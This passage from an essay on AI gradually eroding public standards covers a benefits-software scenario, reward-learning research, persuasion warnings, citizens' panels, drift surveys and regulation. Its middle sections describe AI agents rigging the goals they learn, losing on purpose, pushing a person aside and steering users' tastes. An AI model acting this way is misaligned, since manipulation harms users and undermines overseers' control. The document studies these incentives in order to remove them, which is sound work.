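Loss of control is not always permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A public whose standard had come to follow AI completely might recover if it stopped using AI for a time, or if a later generation distrusted AI.

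### Twenty years of automated decisions

A hypothetical country lets software decide who receives disability benefits. At first, officials check every refusal, and people surveyed say they would accept at most 10 wrongful refusals in 1,000 applications. By the fifth year, officials overturn so few decisions that the legislature drops the checks for simple cases. It holds a public consultation first, but AI writes many of the responses and summarises all of them.

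By the twelfth year, AI assistants explain each refusal clearly and kindly, and few applicants appeal. When the legislature revises the legal limit in the fifteenth year, its AI adviser proposes a figure based on current performance and opinion. In the twentieth year, the software wrongly refuses 30 applicants in 1,000. People say they would accept 28, and the regulator is pressing the agency to close the gap. About a third of voters have known no other system as adults.

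Elections took place on time throughout, the regulator enforced the law, and the software followed its instructions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar future, set around 2049, in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Governments respond to visible emergencies while humans slowly lose influence.

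The figures in the imagined country fit all three outcomes. People may have learned in the sixth year that human officials had always wrongly refused 60 in 1,000 and that a limit of 10 would delay every payment by months, in which case 28 is an informed choice and control is intact. Alternatively, people might still say 10 if they had never got used to the software, and evidence may be slowly moving them back towards that figure. Or they might accept almost anything the software did. The table lists observations that would help distinguish these cases.

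| Event or test | Control intact | Offset and slow | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief software fault in one region adds 5 wrongful refusals per 1,000 | Public pressure brings the rate back to 30 | Most of the rise disappears quickly and the rest over years | Part of the rise remains, and people's limit rises with it |
| A neighbouring country shows that 5 fewer are possible at no extra cost | The rate falls by about 5 within two years and stays down | The rate falls by about 5, but this takes a decade or more | The rate dips while the story is news, then returns to its old path |
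| Researchers ask one group to suppose that the current rate is 30 and another that it is 60, then ask each for its limit | Both groups name about 28 | The second group names a higher figure, but well below 60 | Each group names roughly the figure it heard |

Each observation has its difficulties. Nobody should cause wrongful refusals to test a theory, but agencies often introduce software one region at a time, so accidental faults would allow comparisons between regions. Survey answers tend to drift towards any number people have just heard, so researchers would have to ask again weeks later. If assistants left the neighbouring country out of their answers, people might not react because they never heard the news, even though their standard was unchanged, so observers would need to check what people knew as well as what they wanted.

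The hardest problem is how long it takes to tell slow control from lost control, since the two look alike at first, as they did in the anchor model. Several years of figures after the news from abroad would show whether the rate kept falling or climbed back, but by then the country might have replaced the software twice.

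## Ways to keep the standards independent

Control that works slowly can look like lost control for years, so a public that wants to keep its standards independent can't wait for proof that they have lost their independence. Engineers can remove an AI system's incentive to influence people, people can learn to resist influence, and institutions can keep a standard fixed or record how it changes. Each measure has drawbacks, and the ones that hold a standard most firmly also make it hardest to improve.

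### Learning what people want without steering it

An AI system that learns its goal from people while pursuing it may gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when this can happen. In its example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. She can earn 10 points if her goal is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine.

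Let h be everything she does and hears, π her policy for choosing actions, and R(h) the average of the goals she might hold after h, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is riggable if the expected goal,

Σ P(h | π) R(h),

depends on π. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

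A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals the answer. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The learner can't rig this process, because her choice of parent doesn't change the odds, but she still influences it, because her choice determines the answer whenever the parents disagree.

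Making each goal equally likely does little to stop an agent from manipulating its goals. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess and gives it the goal of making that colour win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that when it plays white, its goal is for black to win, and vice versa. Each goal still has a one-in-two chance, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

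Armstrong and colleagues trained two simulated agents on a version of the child's problem. A small grid contained money, a stethoscope and the two parents. The agent lost 0.1 points per step, and the mother's answer counted as the correct goal. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent's goal was the one it would have learned by following a fixed route to the mother, regardless of what it actually did.

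| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Walked to the mother to hear an answer it could predict, then fetched the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

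In the second case, the standard agent could predict the answer but avoided asking for it, because its goal remained an even mixture of the two until it asked.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have put there had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. A medical chatbot that aimed for the rate of dangerous answers people would have accepted without chatbots would likewise gain nothing by lowering people's expectations.

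But the designers could only estimate that rate, and the chatbot would pursue the estimate, mistakes included. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Nor does the method stop the public's own standard from drifting. If people came to accept more errors for other reasons, they might tell the firm to replace the stricter chatbot with a cheaper one.

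### Ignoring the gains from a changed user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive without working out what people ought to want. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective scores an action a as

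score(a) = the expected reward if the agent takes a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

For the viewer whose taste for true crime grew with each suggestion, 30 true-crime videos score higher than 30 cookery videos only because the suggestions change her taste. If the score is calculated as though she still watches a fifth of the true-crime videos, true crime scores 30 × 0.2 = 6 and cookery scores 15, so the service keeps suggesting cookery.

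In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for going the long way round and 10 for going the short way, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. But if it accidentally knocks the person in, it then takes the short way.

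Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, because the robot still adapts to events. It is less reassuring for the public, because a chatbot built on this principle would have no incentive to lower people's expectations but could still take advantage of lower expectations once they had fallen.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger's simulated news service. Readers' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and predictions stayed about as accurate. But the drift didn't stop, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random suggestions changed their interests. The method protects people only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system's unplanned side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The researchers acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Public tolerance of errors may well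 be unstable, since people can get used to a chatbot's mistakes even if the chatbot gains nothing from it.

Carroll and colleagues later classified this remedy with the natural-shift objectives, so their objections to those apply here too. *MONA* (2025) instead trains a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each step will help later. The system then gains nothing from a long plan that the overseer can't follow. It can still exploit flaws in the reward for a single step, though these are easier to deal with. The method also makes the overseer's approval the reference value, so it needs an overseer whose standards don't drift.

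*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that sees what a person does but not what she prefers. It gives practical methods for the two to learn to work together, eventually scoring at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have scored. Her preferences may change every round, but the proof assumes that the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. If preferences can depend on earlier rounds, the paper finds "fundamental limitations". Those limits apply when an opponent picks preferences to make learning hard, and real people may be easier to learn from. Even so, the guarantee does not cover cases where the assistant's own conduct changes what the person wants.

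### Warning people about bias

People may resist influence better if they expect it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They discussed it for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

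| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Persuasion lost (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | About the same | None detectable |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the party you oppose | 0.93 | 23 per cent (9 to 35) |
| The same, with details and a photograph linking its maker's chief executive to that party | 0.86 | 28 per cent (16 to 40) |

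The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely, from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants given this warning wrote more to the chatbot than the others did and argued back more.

Nearly three-quarters of the persuasion remained despite the warning, and the part it prevented would have moved people towards the expert consensus. The warning also made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, selecting different facts for each group. A warning can therefore work whichever way a chatbot actually leans, so it is as useful for discrediting accurate information as for exposing bias.

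Party loyalty seems to explain much of the effect, and it would not help against a leaning that all chatbots share. If they all made AI rules sound unnecessary, neither party's supporters would have a special reason to be suspicious. The general caution in the second row, which resembles the notices firms already attach to chatbots, had no detectable effect. A more specific warning, that a chatbot's maker profits from weak regulation, might do better, but the experiment did not test one. The experiment also involved only one short conversation, so it can't show whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day.

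### Citizens' panels and AI mediators

A citizens' panel gives a randomly chosen group time to hear evidence, question experts and recommend a policy. France, Canada and Iceland have used large panels for important national decisions. Random selection stops an industry from packing the panel, and the members can examine a standard that most people have got used to. But the members have the same habits as everyone else, so if chatbots have influenced the whole population, they will have influenced the panel too.

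Panels are also expensive and small, and research on whether they lead to better decisions has given mixed results. Wider consultation can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American patients, doctors and members of the public helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. People widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

AI could make deliberation faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and selects a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

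The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one participant also wrote statements as a human mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator. Members' views were closer together after AI mediation, but not when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

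That convergence can help a public press for a standard, such as a limit on chatbot errors, but it may also make the standard less independent. The system selects statements that are likely to win approval, and people's views changed in the process. Support for the majority's position rose, although the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. In a virtual citizens' assembly, separate groups also tended to move the same way on controversial subjects. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI did not explain these shifts, and good arguments could produce the same pattern.

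Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI, did much of this research. A panel on AI regulation would therefore have reason to want a mediator from outside the industry, though this matters little for a subject like the voting age. Organisers could also give the same question to several randomly formed panels, some with an AI mediator and some with a human one. A consistent difference between their recommendations would show that the choice of mediator affects the standard, but it would not show which standard is better.

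AI can also help people talk without drafting their conclusions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested how to word messages in heated political conversations. The users' partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but participants' policy positions did not measurably change. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. This kind of help poses less risk to the standard but does less to produce a decision.

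Who organises public participation matters too. In 2023, OpenAI paid 10 teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A firm that funds a panel can choose the question it answers. For example, a panel that must decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion can't decide that the chatbot shouldn't discuss abortion at all.

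### Recording drift

A survey that repeats one concrete question every year can show whether a standard has moved, but only if enough people answer it. Suppose half the public would accept five dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations, and this share grows by one percentage point a year. With 1,000 respondents a year, chance can produce differences of up to about four points between surveys, so the trend would take four or five years to show clearly. With 10,000 respondents, it would take about two.

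The survey still wouldn't reveal the cause. For that, researchers need a comparison group that has had little contact with AI. They could pay randomly chosen volunteers to avoid chatbots for a year, but that may not undo earlier influence, just as turning off X's ranked feed did not reverse the feed's effects. Studying people before they start using AI would be more informative. For instance, some schools, chosen by lot, could introduce AI tutors a year or two later than others.

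Even pupils with less exposure to AI would read text it had helped to write and talk to friends who used it, so the comparison would miss any influence that reached both groups. The less exposed group would not necessarily have the better standard either, because it might know less about what AI can do. The comparison is useful as a second opinion for legislators or a panel, who could ask why the two groups differ.

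Recording people's reasons along with their answers would help. If respondents in 2027 accept five errors because they believe doctors make ten, and later research finds that doctors make two, a panel in 2037 will know that the figure was based on a mistake.

### Rules against manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Firms that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

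The ban could cover a chatbot that deceives a patient into refusing treatment, but it is unlikely to cover one whose ordinary mistakes gradually lead millions of patients to expect less, because no technique is involved and no single decision does the damage. Proof is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that most popular recommenders are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily examine them, and that even with access, it is hard to establish that users have changed for the worse.

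AI firms have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks in its first framework, from 2023. In April 2025 it dropped the category and left persuasion to other company rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in its 2024 policy but set no threshold, on the grounds that researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough.

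The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap by naming harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. All these rules are better suited to a model that could do severe damage than to a small influence that many models share. Firms also write and revise their own frameworks, so here the controlled system sets part of the standard directly.

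Britain wants an international agreement that goes beyond manipulation. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out Andy Burnham's proposal that humans must always keep control of AI. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
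- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It is still a proposal with no binding text. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

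The second and third guardrails would improve the information people use to judge AI, and the first would protect their ability to act. But AI could satisfy the first and fourth just because the public had come to expect less. An agreement could address this by requiring governments to track the public's standards as well as AI's behaviour.

### Standards that can still improve

The surest way to stop AI from changing a standard is to stop anything from changing it, but a fixed standard can preserve unhealthy beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot. Its designers learn what a man called Charlie wants while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking, and they train it to satisfy those wishes. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

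Societies have also made the mistake of protecting bad standards by law. The American constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade any amendment to that clause before then. This protected the clause from political pressure, including from people who rightly opposed the slave trade. Meadows's advice to keep goals absolute works only if the goals are sound to begin with.

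Three legal arrangements offer different compromises. A fixed floor is a minimum level of protection that no ordinary vote can lower. Slow amendment moves the law part of the way towards current opinion each year. Periodic review changes the law only on set dates. The table compares them with an invented example, in which the law and public opinion both start at a limit of two dangerous answers in 10,000. Slow amendment closes a tenth of the gap between law and opinion each year, and periodic review brings the law into line with current opinion every five years.

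| What happens to opinion | Fixed floor | Slow amendment | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign raises the accepted number by 3 for one year | No change | The limit rises by 0.3, then slowly returns | The limit rises by 3 for five years if the campaign coincides with a review, and otherwise not at all |
| Habit raises the accepted number by 0.2 a year | Still 2 after 20 years | About 4.2 after 20 years | 6 after 20 years |
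| A discovery convinces people that 1 is the right limit | Still 2, unless the law lets people tighten it | Halfway there after about seven years | 1 within five years |

Making standards slow to amend protects them well against a sudden campaign but poorly against habituation, which is also slow. It delays good and bad changes alike, because it tests how long people hold an opinion and not why they hold it. A review that copies current opinion protects the standards no better. But a review panel can ask for reasons, so it could refuse to loosen a limit if people had merely got used to the errors, and accept a change based on new evidence. The independence of its judgement would depend on how independent its members and their information were.

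Another option is to make a limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. This would suit a harm that brings no benefit, but many limits cause other problems when they are strict. For instance, if a strict limit on wrongful refusals of disability benefits delayed every payment, a rule that only allowed tightening would keep the delay.

It therefore seems better to entrench the means of correcting a standard than most of its numbers. A constitution, or a statute that is hard to amend, could guarantee outsiders access to test results, preserve the surveys and comparison groups, and require regular panels that the industry neither funds nor selects. Legislators could then set the permitted rate of dangerous answers by ordinary law and change it after a review. A few fixed limits would still make sense for harms so serious that people are more likely to be talked into accepting them than to discover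 a good reason to. People could also be wrong about which harms need fixed limits.

A review's starting point also matters. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Frequent reviews can catch new techniques quickly, but if reviewers consider only whether the previous year's rule still seems reasonable, many small concessions can add up unnoticed. If they also went back to the original limit and the reasons given for it, they would have to justify the total change.
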